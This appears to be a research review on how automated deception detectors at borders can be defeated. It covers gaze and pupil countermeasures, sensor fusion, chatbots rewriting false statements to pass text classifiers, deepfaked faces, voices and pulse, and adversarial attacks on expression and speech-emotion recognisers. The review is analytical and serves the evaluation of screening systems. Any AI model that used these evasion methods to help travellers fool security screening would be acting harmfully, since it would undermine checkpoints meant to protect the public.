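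The experiment had no group of innocent students who tried to manipulate the kiosk. An honest traveller who has read about pupil cameras might also strain to stay calm when a picture of a bomb appears. If that effort also widens the pupils, it partly explains the large response in the group that tried everything, and some honest travellers' pupils would widen for the same reason.

### Choosing where to look

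People can choose where to look, although they cannot shrink their pupils at will. This matters for tests that show several pictures at once and record which ones attract the eyes, because these tests rely mostly on fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements*, Nahari, Lancry-Dayan and colleagues (2019) showed people sets of four faces, some of which included a friend's photograph from Facebook. The viewers only had to report on which side of the screen a grey dot appeared. The researchers told 33 people to hide that they knew anyone, without explaining how, and they still looked at the friend more than at the other faces. Another 28 were told to look at all the faces equally, and the preference disappeared.

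The same laboratory had earlier used the same display with a different task. Viewers had to memorise the four faces, then report whether a single face shown next had been among them. A friend's face is easier to memorise than a stranger's, so after a first glance at the friend, people spent most of their time on the strangers. They couldn't fully suppress this pattern even when the researchers told them to look at all the faces equally. A classifier got more than 88% of cases right, with an AUC of at least 0.89. The memory task seems to have helped detection because viewers who looked at all the faces equally would do worse at it.

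Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how well a gaze test works when guilty people do their best to avoid detection. Both used a mock theft and sets of four pictures, without coaching the participants.

In the less favourable one, *Looking to Deceive* (2026), Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues divided 75 psychology students into three equal groups. The guilty students stole an envelope from a professor's office and then tried to avoid detection. The "informed innocent" students learned the same details from a newspaper article with pictures, and the researchers told them to look naturally. The remaining students knew only that a theft had taken place. Everyone then read sentences such as "From the professor's office, I stole" and looked at four pictures for five seconds.

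The best classifiers distinguished informed from uninformed innocents with 92% accuracy, so the test could detect recognition when nobody was hiding it. The four classifiers distinguished guilty from uninformed students with 48% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best one identified only 56% of the guilty students. Averaged over the relevant pictures and the matching irrelevant ones, informed innocents spent 35% of their time looking at the picture in question, guilty students 24%, and uninformed students 23%, compared with the 25% expected if they had divided their time evenly among four pictures.

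It is less certain why the signal disappeared. Milosavljević and colleagues didn't ask the guilty students what they had done during the test, and concede that some may have stopped paying attention. The sentences may also have exaggerated the contrast. The instructions said that one picture correctly completed each sentence, so informed students with nothing to hide had good reason to look at the answer. Even so, a test that loses its signal as soon as people want to hide something fails at its main purpose. It would also flag innocent people who had read the newspaper, even if nobody tried to manipulate it.

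Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) got a far better result in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*. Their 39 participants, mostly students and university staff, each took an eye-tracking test and a polygraph test about a stolen exam. The eye-tracking classifier classified 37 of them (94.9%) correctly. It missed two of the 20 guilty people and cleared all 19 innocent ones.

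Several differences in design could explain the gap between the two experiments. Celniak's participants saw each set three times, for 7.5 seconds each, and were told to familiarise themselves with all four pictures. Milosavljević and colleagues suggest that this instruction left less room for deliberate control. They also point out that their own participants were psychology students, who are used to experiments. Their last explanation is pupil size, which Celniak's team could measure because they kept the lighting constant. This is the least convincing explanation, because the guilty group's median pupil size at the relevant pictures was slightly smaller than the innocent group's, not larger.

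The 94.9% figure is probably too high. Celniak and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same data, and the other two reached only 64% and 74%. They also tried many settings for each classifier and apparently judged them on the same 39 people whose results they report. With so few people, the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck.

### Eye tracking compared with the polygraph

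The polygraph test correctly classified 30 of 34 participants (88.2%). The difference from eye tracking was not statistically significant. An examiner had excluded five of the original 39 recordings after seeing signs of physical manipulation, such as deep breathing or hand movements. Three of the five came from guilty people and two from innocent people.

How to count those five people depends on what an operator would do with them. If the operator referred all five, the polygraph would have stopped 18 of the 20 guilty people, the same number as the eye tracker, but also four of the 19 innocent people, compared with none for the eye tracker. If the operator let all five through, the polygraph would have caught only 15 of the 20 guilty people.

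Two of the four innocent people in that count were ordinary false positives. For each of four questions, the examiner gave two points if the target produced the largest of five sweating responses and one point if it produced the second largest. A total of at least five points was treated as a sign of recognition. An innocent person whose responses fall in random order has about a 10% chance of reaching that total, so this rule would produce about two errors among 17 innocent people even if nobody interfered.

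Celniak and colleagues call resistance to manipulation a crucial advantage of eye tracking, arguing that people have less conscious control over their eye movements than over their breathing or muscles. Their experiment didn't establish this resistance, since they asked guilty participants to avoid detection but gave them no tactics. They list a test with coached participants as future work.

In a direct comparison, however, manipulation affected fixations and blinks more than it affected the bodily responses that a polygraph records. Peth, Suchotzki and Gamer (2016), in *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test*, had 60 people commit a mock crime and assigned them to physical manipulation, mental manipulation or none. Another 20 people were innocent. Fixations and blinks did reveal knowledge of the crime. Among the bodily responses, sweating was more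 vulnerable than heart rate or breathing, and physical tactics worked better than mental ones.

However, eye tracking covers several signals, and they don't all respond in the same way. Millen, Hope and Hillstrom (2020), in *Eye spy a liar*, showed students one photograph at a time and offered them money if they could hide which ones they recognised. The number of fixations gave an AUC of 0.83 for faces of people they knew personally, while average fixation length gave only 0.59. For faces the students had just learned from a photograph, the number of fixations gave 0.67. Recognition was therefore harder to detect when the memory was weak, without any special skill on the student's part.

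These results are weak evidence of resistance, because the students had little idea what to do. Of the 27 who described their tactics with faces, 18 had only tried to behave the same way each time. In an earlier experiment, Millen and Hancock (2019) gave participants informed strategies and could still tell when participants personally knew a face. Celniak and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that coached people's fixations became even longer, which would make fixation length a stronger signal.

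People can also use their eyes to mislead as well as to conceal. Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025), in *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, had people choose a playing card and then use their eyes to reveal it, conceal it or pretend to have chosen another. A classifier distinguished revealing from concealing with up to 74% accuracy. When it also had to recognise pretending, accuracy fell to 49%. Part of that fall is expected, because guessing is right 33% of the time with three options and 50% with two. Still, the classifier was wrong about half the time, and a guilty person who draws attention to a baseline item can raise the baseline, making their response to the relevant item stand out less.

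### Whether more sensors would help

Twyman and colleagues propose measuring many different signals at once, which engineers call sensor fusion. They reason that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so they can't control their pupils, posture, voice and gaze together. For fusion to protect against manipulation, the signals must also fail independently, and the classifier must still work when some of them are false.

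The kiosk experiment gives some support to the point about attention, because the students who tried to control everything had the largest pupil response. But they also had the smallest changes in movement and pitch. Neither change differed reliably from that in the group without manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether they controlled those signals. Attention is also less of a limit for someone who has practised a tactic until it is automatic, and a drug needs no attention during the interview.

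A manipulator may not need to defeat every signal. Suppose a detector averages three z-scores and refers anyone whose average is above 1.5. An unprepared smuggler scores 2.0 on all three. If manipulation lowers one score to 0.8, as in the earlier example, the average is 1.6 and the smuggler is still referred. If it lowers two, the average is 1.2 and the smuggler passes, even though the third score is still 2.0. Fusion makes the task harder in this example because the smuggler has to lower two scores instead of one.

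How much harder it is to hide several signals than one depends on whether a tactic tends to hide them in the same attempts. If it hides each of three signals in 30% of attempts, it hides all three in about 3% of attempts when the failures are independent, and in 30% when they always happen together.

The polygraph evidence suggests that the signals are partly independent, since manipulation weakened detection from sweating but not from breathing. The stillness results are also encouraging, because a tactic that adds activity at the baseline can hide a signal that rises at the target but make one that falls easier to detect. Peth and colleagues found that a combined score of bodily responses still separated guilty from innocent people, whichever tactic the guilty used. Combining different kinds of measures also gave relatively stable results under mental manipulation, although individual signals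 became much less effective. This is the best evidence here for combining measures, but it comes from 60 guilty people divided among three conditions.

Other signals are less independent than they look. Twyman and colleagues cite evidence that a common mechanism drives both pupil widening and sweating when someone recognises a concealed item, so combining the two would give less protection than combining either with an unrelated signal. A poor memory of the target can also weaken all the signals at once, and extra sensors can't help if the person doesn't recognise the target. Twyman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people who had been drunk during a mock crime were harder to detect with both main polygraph formats.

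In *Robustness of Multiple Indicators in Automated Screening Systems for Deception Detection* (2015), Twyman, Proudfoot and colleagues tested a system with several signals under normal conditions and under mental and physical manipulation. They concluded that more signals might increase accuracy "if classification algorithms can compensate" for attempts to defeat the system. This condition is the hardest part of the argument to satisfy, because a classifier trained on people who don't manipulate their signals learns to rely on whichever signals work best for those people, and these may be the first to fail when someone does.

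Milosavljević's experiment shows how this could happen. The selection procedure almost always kept the measures of how long people looked at a picture when the task was to recognise informed innocents, but those measures were much less useful for recognising guilty people who were hiding something. For that task, the procedure relied on the number of fixations and glances, and even these barely helped. A detector trained on informed innocents would therefore have given the most weight to the measures that the guilty people had learned to control.

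Developers could add examples of manipulation to the training data, but the classifier would then learn to handle those tactics and not necessarily new ones. They could also have the detector flag anyone with even one suspicious signal, so that faking the others wouldn't help, but this would produce more false positives. If each of three independent signals wrongly flags 10% of honest travellers, together they flag about 27%. A classifier that could detect interference from the readings would avoid this trade-off, but recognising manipulation is itself difficult.

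### Tests that seemed resistant at first

David Lykken, who introduced the concealed information test, argued in 1960 that it was resistant to manipulation. Later researchers found several tactics that reduced its accuracy, as Twyman and colleagues recount. A new test often seems resistant only because the tactics that beat the old one don't apply to it.

Tests based on brain waves followed the same course. Electrodes on the scalp record the P300, an electrical response that appears roughly a third of a second after a person sees something rare and meaningful. Early versions were easy to manipulate. In 2008 researchers introduced the Complex Trial Protocol, which made the known tactics easy to spot. By 2011 two teams had substantially reduced its accuracy with a slightly modified tactic. Other studies have mostly found the protocol accurate and hard to manipulate, so one successful attack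 doesn't make a test useless, but anyone who calls a test resistant should list the tactics that have been tried against it.

A newer brain-wave test tells people, as they go along, how well they are hiding what they know, and measures their response to this feedback as a second signal. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, trained participants to use mental countermeasures against the test. The P300 response to the concealed items became less useful, but the response to the feedback still gave an AUC of 0.86. This supports the idea that one signal can fail while another still works. However, the tactic was developed against tests that measured recognition, and a person who knew that the feedback response mattered might prepare for that instead.

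The kiosk results have the same limitation. The students used tactics originally developed against the polygraph, and Twyman and colleagues acknowledge that other tactics may work better against contact-free sensors. The students also had only a few minutes to learn and practise on their own, and the worst they could expect was to miss out on $20. The researchers argue that most real attempts involve little preparation, since few people train at length before smuggling something into a sports arena. That assumption is reasonable for casual smugglers but poor for an organised group that can choose its courier and spend weeks preparing them. The experiment has no data on the effect of that much practice.

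## Answers prepared or rewritten to sound truthful

A smuggler can prepare a story as well as a calm manner. iBorderCtrl and the AVATAR kiosks in Nogales did not assess the wording of answers, but a language classifier detects deception from text alone. A person can manipulate it by changing their account rather than their behavior. Chatbots have made this easy because they can rewrite a page in seconds, even for someone who doesn't know which words affect the score.

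### How a language classifier works

Developers collect typed or transcribed statements that they can label truthful or deceptive. Software turns each statement into numbers, and a model learns which patterns of numbers go with which label. The simplest models use counts of words and short phrases. Kleinberg and colleagues built one from 321 such counts, and most of its ten most useful terms referred to time, such as "ago", "year" and "day". Other models use counts of words in categories, such as words about seeing and hearing. The most elaborate start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on the labelled statements.

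Psychologists have suggested several reasons why this might work. Someone who lived through an event remembers what they saw and heard and where things were, so a true account should contain more of this detail than an invented one. Liars may avoid details someone could check, such as a companion's name or a card payment. They may also refer to themselves less, or use simpler language because lying takes effort.

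These are all differences in the text, and the classifier doesn't check the facts. If it counts named places as checkable details, an invented hotel counts as much as a real one.

### How often it is right without an attacker

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4% (95% range 71.2% to 77.4%), compared with 50% for guessing. This is close to iBorderCtrl's figure for unseen people, but it is based on 97 datasets instead of 32 volunteers. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%. Judging only by the amount of checkable detail gives 59.7%.

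Newer techniques have barely improved the average result. Fine-tuned language models did a few percentage points better than simple statistical models, while large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, did slightly worse. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

Accuracy at a checkpoint would probably be lower than 74.4%. About one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a classifier could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 80.5% for models built on online experiments but only 62.0%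 for those built on in-person experiments, which are closer to a border interview. The in-person estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 45% to 76%.

Accuracy also falls when the subject changes, even without manipulation. The classifier that Pfründer and colleagues later attacked was 78% accurate on the kind of personal stories it was trained on, but 59% on trial testimony, 57% on hotel reviews, 56% on statements about people's intentions and 51% on typed opinions. It missed half of the lies about intentions and labelled 92% of the truthful opinions deceptive. An operator who used such a classifier to screen travel plans might get very poor detection even if nobody tried to fool it.

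### Lies inside mostly true stories

Most of these experiments compare a true story with an entirely invented one, but real liars often change only part of a true story. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to describe a personal experience, and then to write a version with false information that would gain them an advantage, such as talking a ticket inspector out of a fine. The typical deceptive version was two-thirds true, and the writers drew much of the rest from their other experiences. A fine-tuned language model told the two versions apart with only 64% accuracy.

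People mix lies with true details whether or not a classifier will read their answers, so most of the accuracy lost to such answers is ordinary error rather than manipulation. For example, a smuggler might tell the truth about his hotel booking and his cousin in the city and lie in only one sentence, about the suitcase, which leaves the classifier little evidence of deception.

### Rewriting with and without knowledge of the detector

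Kleinberg and colleagues had versions of GPT-4 rewrite each of 262 invented stories once and left 243 true stories unchanged. They tested the rewrites against the simple word-count model described above and a fine-tuned language model. In the first of two experiments, they asked GPT-4 to make the lies seem true to people, with or without advice from research on how liars behave. In the second, they asked it to fool either human readers who judge a story by its detail or the word-count model. For the word-count model, they told GPT-4 what kind of model it faced, which terms mattered most and how truthful the original story had scored.

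| Version of the invented stories | Word-count model: accuracy | Word-count model: lies caught | Fine-tuned model: accuracy | Fine-tuned model: lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| Rewritten for people, no advice | 64% | 81% | 71% | 65% |
| Rewritten for people, with advice | 65% | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| Rewritten for people who look for detail | 63% | 77% | not tested | not tested |
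| Rewritten for the word-count model | 51% | 55% | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing, when the rewriting was aimed at the word-count model, but stayed well above chance when it was aimed at someone else. Kleinberg and colleagues report a range of 63% to 78% for the second case, but 78% is the fine-tuned model's result on the original stories. Its best result on rewritten stories was 77%.

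The attack cut the share of lies that the word-count model caught from 80% to 55%. The model's accuracy under attack was only 51% because it also flagged 54% of the true stories as lies, as it had before the attack.

Human readers showed the same pattern. Those who rated only how detailed each story was rated the true stories 0.30 standard deviations higher than the original lies. The difference disappeared when the lies were rewritten to fool these readers, but was 0.36 when the lies were rewritten to fool the word-count model. Readers who judged truthfulness directly did no better than chance, even on the originals. An officer who reviews a written statement is therefore not a dependable backup for the classifier, at least if the traveller has guessed what the officer looks for.

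An attacker who knows nothing about the detector is at a disadvantage but can still gain from a rewrite. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that attackers need to know their target. That holds for the word-count model, where rewriting for a different target had almost no effect, but it holds less well for the fine-tuned model. Rewriting without advice lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only seven points, but the share of missed lies rose from 20% to 35%. Accuracy changed about half as much because it also counts the true stories, which nobody had rewritten. Plain paraphrases got about a third of the lies past Pfründer's classifier, which suggests the same weakness in another fine-tuned model.

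It is unclear how well the fine-tuned model in Kleinberg's experiment would have performed on text rewritten to fool it. The researchers targeted the word-count model because they could see which words it relied on and because its performance had not dropped in the first experiment.

### Rewriting with a score after every try

Pfründer and colleagues told their attackers less about how the classifier worked but showed them a score after every try. They analysed 501 attack sequences, 223 by people and 278 by Llama 3.3, an openly available language model. The model got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier, compared with 52.7% for people. It also needed fewer tries, reaching its largest effect on a lie after 2.4 on average, compared with 4.2 for people.

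The researchers chose Llama 3.3 as the most effective of three candidates, so the 90.6% is the result for a well-chosen tool. The other two models were newer, which shows that a newer model isn't necessarily better at this task. An attacker might have to try several.

The attackers worked only on stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence. Without any attack, the classifier missed 17% of the lies in the full test set. If the lies it caught with less confidence are no harder to disguise, rewriting by the model would raise the share of lies that pass as truthful from 17% to about 92%.

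The model's rewrites made almost every story look more truthful. Even when the task was to make a true story look false, the rewrites contained more of the detail associated with real memories, so the model nearly always failed. People raised or lowered the same cues depending on whether they wanted a story to look true or false. The model's bias does not hinder someone trying to get a lie past a classifier, since that person only needs the story to look true.

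### Why the AUC stayed high

The model's rewriting made far more lies pass than people's did, yet the classifier's AUC was 0.77 after the model's rewriting and only 0.59 after people's. The AUC makes the model's rewriting look much less serious because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the verdict depends on which side of the threshold each score falls.

Suppose three true stories have deception scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and three rewritten lies have scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48. The threshold is 0.50, so all three lies pass. Yet the lie scores higher than the true story in seven of the nine pairs of one lie and one true story, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

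Similarly, in the experiment, the model lowered the classifier's confidence that a story was a lie by about 59 percentage points on average, from between 80 and 100 percent. This took most lies below the threshold. But the scores of the true stories changed little or not at all, and many of these stories still looked more truthful than the disguised lies. People, by contrast, also made about half of the true stories look false. This disrupted the ranking much more and lowered the AUC, but few travellers have a reason to make a true story look false.

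Lowering the threshold might not solve the operator's problem, despite the AUC of 0.77. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.25 would catch all three lies and flag one honest person. But each attack in the experiment stopped as soon as the verdict changed. With a lower threshold, the attackers would have kept rewriting, and the scores might also have stopped ranking most lies above honest answers.

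Comparing the results with the AUC before the attack also understates the damage. Pfründer and colleagues report that AUC as 0.86, but this is for the full test set. In the stories they selected, every lie had a deception score of at least 0.80 and every true story had a score of at most 0.20, which guaranteed an AUC of 1. It fell to 0.77 when the model rewrote the stories and to 0.59 when people did. Some of the fall would have happened with any change to the text, because scores near the end of a scale have little room to move except toward the middle.

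### From written stories to a checkpoint

A written statement submitted before travel is the closest match to these experiments. The traveller types it at home, has time, and can use a chatbot without anyone noticing. Pfründer's stories were around 500 characters long, about the length of a full answer on a form. The main difference is that the traveller normally gets no score, so the first-try success rate of 53.8% is a better guide than 90.6%. Even that may be too high, because the attacker already knew how the classifier had scored the original story.

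Forms also include questions about the future, and travellers have no memories of sights and sounds to report from a trip they haven't taken. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) lists nine earlier experiments on travel plans. The most common result was no difference in detail between liars and truth-tellers, but liars gave fewer details in some comparisons and more in others. At a British airport, passengers who lied about the purpose of their trip gave as much detail as honest ones, though their accounts were less plausible. If the direction of a cue changes between experiments, a classifier trained on one group of travellers may misclassify another.

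A live interview about luggage differs even more from the rewriting experiments. The virtual security guard in the *Jumping the gun* experiment asked, among other things, whether the traveller had packed the bag and whether it contained any sharp objects. An answer of "no" gives a classifier no wording to analyse and a chatbot nothing to improve. In *Aviation security by consent*, Dando and Ormerod (2020) found that real passengers spoke an average of 26 words in the standard security interview for flights from London Heathrow to the United States, although the agents asked about 27 questions. Some frequent flyers answered before the agent had finished asking. Kleinberg's stories, by comparison, averaged about 280 words. The rewriting experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about such an interview, except that a language classifier would have very little text to analyse.

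### Questions that the liar has not prepared for

Liars usually rehearse answers to the questions they expect, so researchers who design interviews suggest asking unexpected ones, such as how the person planned the trip or where they sat in a restaurant. An honest person can answer from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer on the spot and keep it consistent with everything said so far.

A review of interviewing methods that make lying harder, including unexpected questions, reported 71% accuracy, compared with 56% for standard interviews. But Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, recount the objection that the 71% combines people's judgements with statistical classifications of coded transcripts. When scored separately, people were 62% accurate and the statistical methods 78%.

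Their own experiment supports this. Sixty students did a task that involved fetching boxes from another building on campus, and another 60 only pretended to have done it. Ten trained interviewers asked fixed lists of questions and then judged whether each student was lying. Unexpected questions didn't make their judgements more accurate than chance. But other people who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially when they were about places and times. The answers seem to contain some evidence that a busy interviewer misses. Software that analyses the transcript might detect it, but the experiment didn't test a classifier.

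*The detection of faked identity using unexpected questions and mouse dynamics* cites another experiment, which correctly classified 78% of truth-tellers and 83% of liars by comparing how detailed their answers were to expected and unexpected questions. Results for future plans are weaker. Bogaard and colleagues had 77 students prepare to install software on a university computer. About half of them were planning to install a virus, with a harmless presentation program as their cover story. Someone who appeared to be an IT employee stopped each student and asked ten questions, five of them about planning details that the student was unlikely to have prepared for. The liars' answers to both kinds of question were as detailed and plausible as the honest students'. Unexpected questions are not a reliable control by themselves, and border officers ask about future plans more than most interviewers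 do.

### Details that somebody can check

An interviewer can also ask for facts that can be checked, such as a named contact, a receipt or a booking. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, this works even when the interviewer tells everyone why. Honest people then supply more such facts, while liars must either give few or risk giving some that expose them. This is an important advantage against attackers who adapt, because most other cues lose their value once liars know about them.

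The advantage depends on the risk that someone will check the details. A classifier that only counts names, dates and places creates no such risk, and a chatbot can supply as many of them as the traveller wants. If an officer looks up a hotel stay the chatbot invented, or the system checks it against a linked database, the false detail can count against the traveller. Honest travellers can fail the same check when a record is wrong or they misremember a date, so a mismatch justifies another question but does not prove a lie.

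A match with records proves little about intentions either. A smuggler can book a room and actually stay in it. Checking records forces a liar to build the cover story out of true facts, which takes time and money and leaves evidence for investigators. But it can't reveal a purpose that isn't in any record. None of the interview experiments described here measured how many more liars such checks would catch.

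### A trial with paid liars at real airports

The strongest evidence for better questioning comes from a field trial reported in *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015). Ormerod and Dando compared the standard interview, in which agents ask scripted questions and look for signs of nervousness, with a method they call controlled cognitive engagement. Human agents conducted both types of interview without AI.

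In the new method, the agent begins with friendly conversation, which also shows how the passenger normally talks. The agent then asks open questions that commit the passenger to an account of who they are and what they are doing. Finally, the agent tests that account by asking for something the passenger should know if it is true. Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives the example of asking someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university. The agent goes through this cycle up to three times before deciding, and the whole interview takes about three minutes.

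The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents from seven large European airports to two weeks of training in the method, and the other 83 kept to the standard interview. (Ormerod and Dando give the number of trained agents as 97 in an article in The Conversation.) Over eight months, 204 mock passengers tried to get through with a false background. They had a week to research their story and practised it with an experimenter. Each had a valid ticket and a matching record in the airline's database. They received £60, and another £60 if they got past the agent. The trial was double-blind. There was about one mock passenger for every 1,000 real ones, so agents couldn't do well by suspecting everybody.

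Agents using the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, while those using the standard method detected less than 5%. The published accounts do not make clear whether each method was tested on all 204 mock passengers or only some of them, but the gap is too large to be due to chance in either case. Ormerod and Dando's 2015 slides show the gap in two separate rounds, with 63.4% against 2.7% in the first and 74.1% against 0% in the second.

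Under both methods, agents judged less than 1% of real passengers to be deceptive, so the improvement didn't come from flagging more people. Nobody knows how many of those flagged passengers were lying. If the rate was 0.5% (an invented figure within that range), screening 100,000 real passengers and 100 known liars would produce about 500 flags on the passengers and 66 on the liars. Roughly one flag in nine would then fall on a known liar, although known liars would be only about one in a thousand of the people screened. At its published error rates, iBorderCtrl would flag more than 24,000 of the same 100,000 passengers if all of them were honest.

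Part of the explanation is probably that the new method makes people talk. Dando and Ormerod compared 60 real passengers under each method. Agents using the new method asked about ten questions instead of 27, yet their passengers spoke 203 words instead of 26 and revealed about 18 pieces of information instead of one. These passengers also enjoyed the interview more. Criminals could also rehearse answers to scripted questions about luggage and plans, according to a summary from the University of Wolverhampton.

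Detection rates would probably be lower against real smugglers, because the mock passengers were defending a background that wasn't theirs, which is what the method tests. A courier who is a student visiting a cousin can answer every question about studies and cousins truthfully and lie only about the bag. The psychologist Mark Frank, whom Bower quotes, also points out that the mock passengers faced no arrest or public shame, so they might have shown few signs of nerves, which would have put the standard method at a disadvantage. Ormerod and Dando developed the new method and market it through a company, so an independent repetition would be very useful.

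In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, the interviewers had to follow a fixed list of questions, whereas the airport agents could build each question on the previous answer. The agents also had two weeks of training and many real passengers to practise on. The freedom to follow up may matter more than surprise alone. It is also the hardest part to automate, and an avatar with a fixed stock of questions lacks it. An avatar that adapts its questions, as SensAI Veritas advertises for Gateway, might have it, but the trial is not evidence that it works.

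### A traveller with live help from AI

The mock passengers had to answer from memory because the trial took place before chatbots were in common use. A traveller who answers from home today could use a chatbot to suggest replies as the questions are asked. It could supply public facts, such as the route from Oxford's station to the university, so questions about them would be a poor test of the traveller's past.

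None of the experiments described here gave liars this kind of help, so they don't show how far it would weaken the method. Reading out a chatbot's suggestion takes time and may sound unnatural, and a private detail the chatbot invents can contradict what the traveller said earlier or what a record shows. But a chatbot can keep track of the whole story better than a nervous person can. Honest travellers also pause, especially in a foreign language, so an interviewer who treated every delay as a sign of outside help would wrongly accuse some of them.

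Where the interview takes place probably matters more than how clever the questions are. At a staffed desk, an officer can ask the traveller to put the phone away, which restores most of the conditions of the airport trial. The traveller could still rehearse with a chatbot beforehand. The mock passengers in the trial had a week of preparation and practice with a human partner, and trained agents still caught two thirds of them, so ordinary rehearsal doesn't defeat the method. A chatbot could ask a liar many more unexpected questions in that week, but nobody in the trial prepared that way.

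## False faces, voices and video

A traveller interviewed at home can fake the video and audio as well as the answers. At a kiosk, the operator owns the equipment, but the traveller still decides what to put in front of the camera.

In a presentation attack, the person shows the sensor something false, such as a mask, a replayed video or a synthetic voice from a loudspeaker. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and inserts the false material later in the process. The European technical specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) defines injection as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts features from it. In iBorderCtrl, that would mean replacing the film before the software converted it into 38 channels.

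"Presentation" and "injection" describe how false data enters a system, while an "adversarial example" is a kind of false data, such as a photograph of a dog altered so that a classifier labels it a cat. Someone can present an adversarial pattern to the camera by wearing it, for instance on a pair of glasses, or can alter the video digitally and inject it. Blocking injection therefore stops the digitally altered video but not the worn pattern.

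### Keeping the passport and changing the behaviour

Most work on fake faces and voices is about impersonation. An impersonator has to resemble a particular victim, so comparing their face with the victim's passport photograph helps to catch them. Someone who wants to fool a deception detector can travel on their own passport and needs to alter only their expression, gaze, tone of voice or apparent pulse. Identity matching can then succeed even though the behavioural evidence is false. In the iBorderCtrl pilot, for example, the guard's face comparison would have correctly confirmed such a traveller's identity.

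Speech engineers treat changing a speaker's identity and changing the emotion in a voice as separate tasks. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes voice conversion, which makes one person sound like another, from emotional voice conversion, which changes the emotion but keeps the words and the speaker's identity. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which entrants had to hide who was speaking while preserving the emotion. If software can change either one without the other, recognising the speaker is no evidence that the tone is real.

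The traveller's one advantage over an impersonator is unlimited footage of their own face. But an impersonator knows what the result should look like, while the traveller has to guess which expressions or pitch the detector scores as honest.

A traveller could have somebody else answer the questions, using software to put the traveller's face over the stand-in's. The face check at the border would expose an ordinary stand-in, but here it would compare the traveller's passport with a copy of the traveller's own face. The detector may also pick up the stand-in's pulse, in which case it would be scoring a calm person with nothing to hide. German researchers found that deepfake videos kept the heartbeat of the person in the original footage, according to the science news service idw.

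### Attacks on parts of a detector

No published experiment appears to have used false video, a false voice or a false pulse to manipulate a deception detector's score, let alone that of a screening system in use. The direct attacks by Kleinberg's and Pfründer's teams changed only text. *SVC 2026* (2026) describes a competition that tests how well deception detectors using video and sound work on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. The competition measures ordinary error, which is a serious problem in this field, rather than error caused by an attack.

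The closest evidence comes from attacks on components, such as programs that recognise expressions or estimate a pulse. A deception detector that relies on such a component will receive false information if the attack works. Whether its verdict changes depends on how much weight it gives to that information and what else it measures.

### Facial expression

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, attacked three leading programs that sort photographs of faces into seven basic expressions. They also tested their own classifier, built from an image generator. It estimates, in effect, how well a description of each expression would help to reconstruct the photograph, and chooses the best one. The table shows the percentage of photographs each program classified correctly.

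| Program | Clean images | Heavy random noise | Attack using only the program's outputs | Attack with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92 | 71 | 70 | 16 |
| POSTER | 92 | 46 | 71 | 34 |
| POSTER++ | 92 | 36 | 71 | 26 |
| Dong's classifier | 89 | 84 | 83 | 72 |

A poor camera in bad light could produce something similar to the random noise without an attacker. The noise did more damage to POSTER and POSTER++ than the attack that used only their outputs. The attack with full access changed the pixels far less than the noise did, but it did the most damage to all four programs because it aimed each change at their weaknesses.

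Dong's classifier resisted the attacks much better, but scored about three percentage points lower on clean images. It is also slower, processing 34 images a second compared with 68 to 192 for the others, though that would be just fast enough for iBorderCtrl's 30 frames a second. The attacks were standard ones that weren't designed for this unusual type of classifier, so an adaptive attacker might do better than the last row suggests.

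The test conditions behind these results differ from those at a checkpoint. The programs were tested on still photographs, and the attacker needed digital access to them, which at a border would mean injecting altered images into the system. The tests also counted any program error as a success. A traveller gains nothing if a program mistakes fear for disgust, and would need errors that make their answers look truthful.

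On the other hand, an attack on a deception detector that averages over time may not need to cause many errors. In the earlier hypothetical iBorderCtrl answer, 115 of the 200 slots score +0.4, the rest score −0.4, and the verdict is "deceptive". If an attack moves 28 of those 115 slots, about a quarter, to the truthful side, the average falls from +0.06 to about −0.05 and the verdict becomes "truthful". Nobody has shown that an attack can flip even that many slots, but the photograph results give no reason to think it would be hard for someone with full access.

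### Tone of voice

Attacks on programs that recognise emotion in speech have been even more effective. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) tested three large speech models on recordings that each expressed one of four emotions. The models were right 67.5% to 71.2% of the time without an attack and 0.8% to 1.3% under attack. The attacks added sound with about a thousandth of the energy of the speech, though the researchers note that listeners might still notice it.

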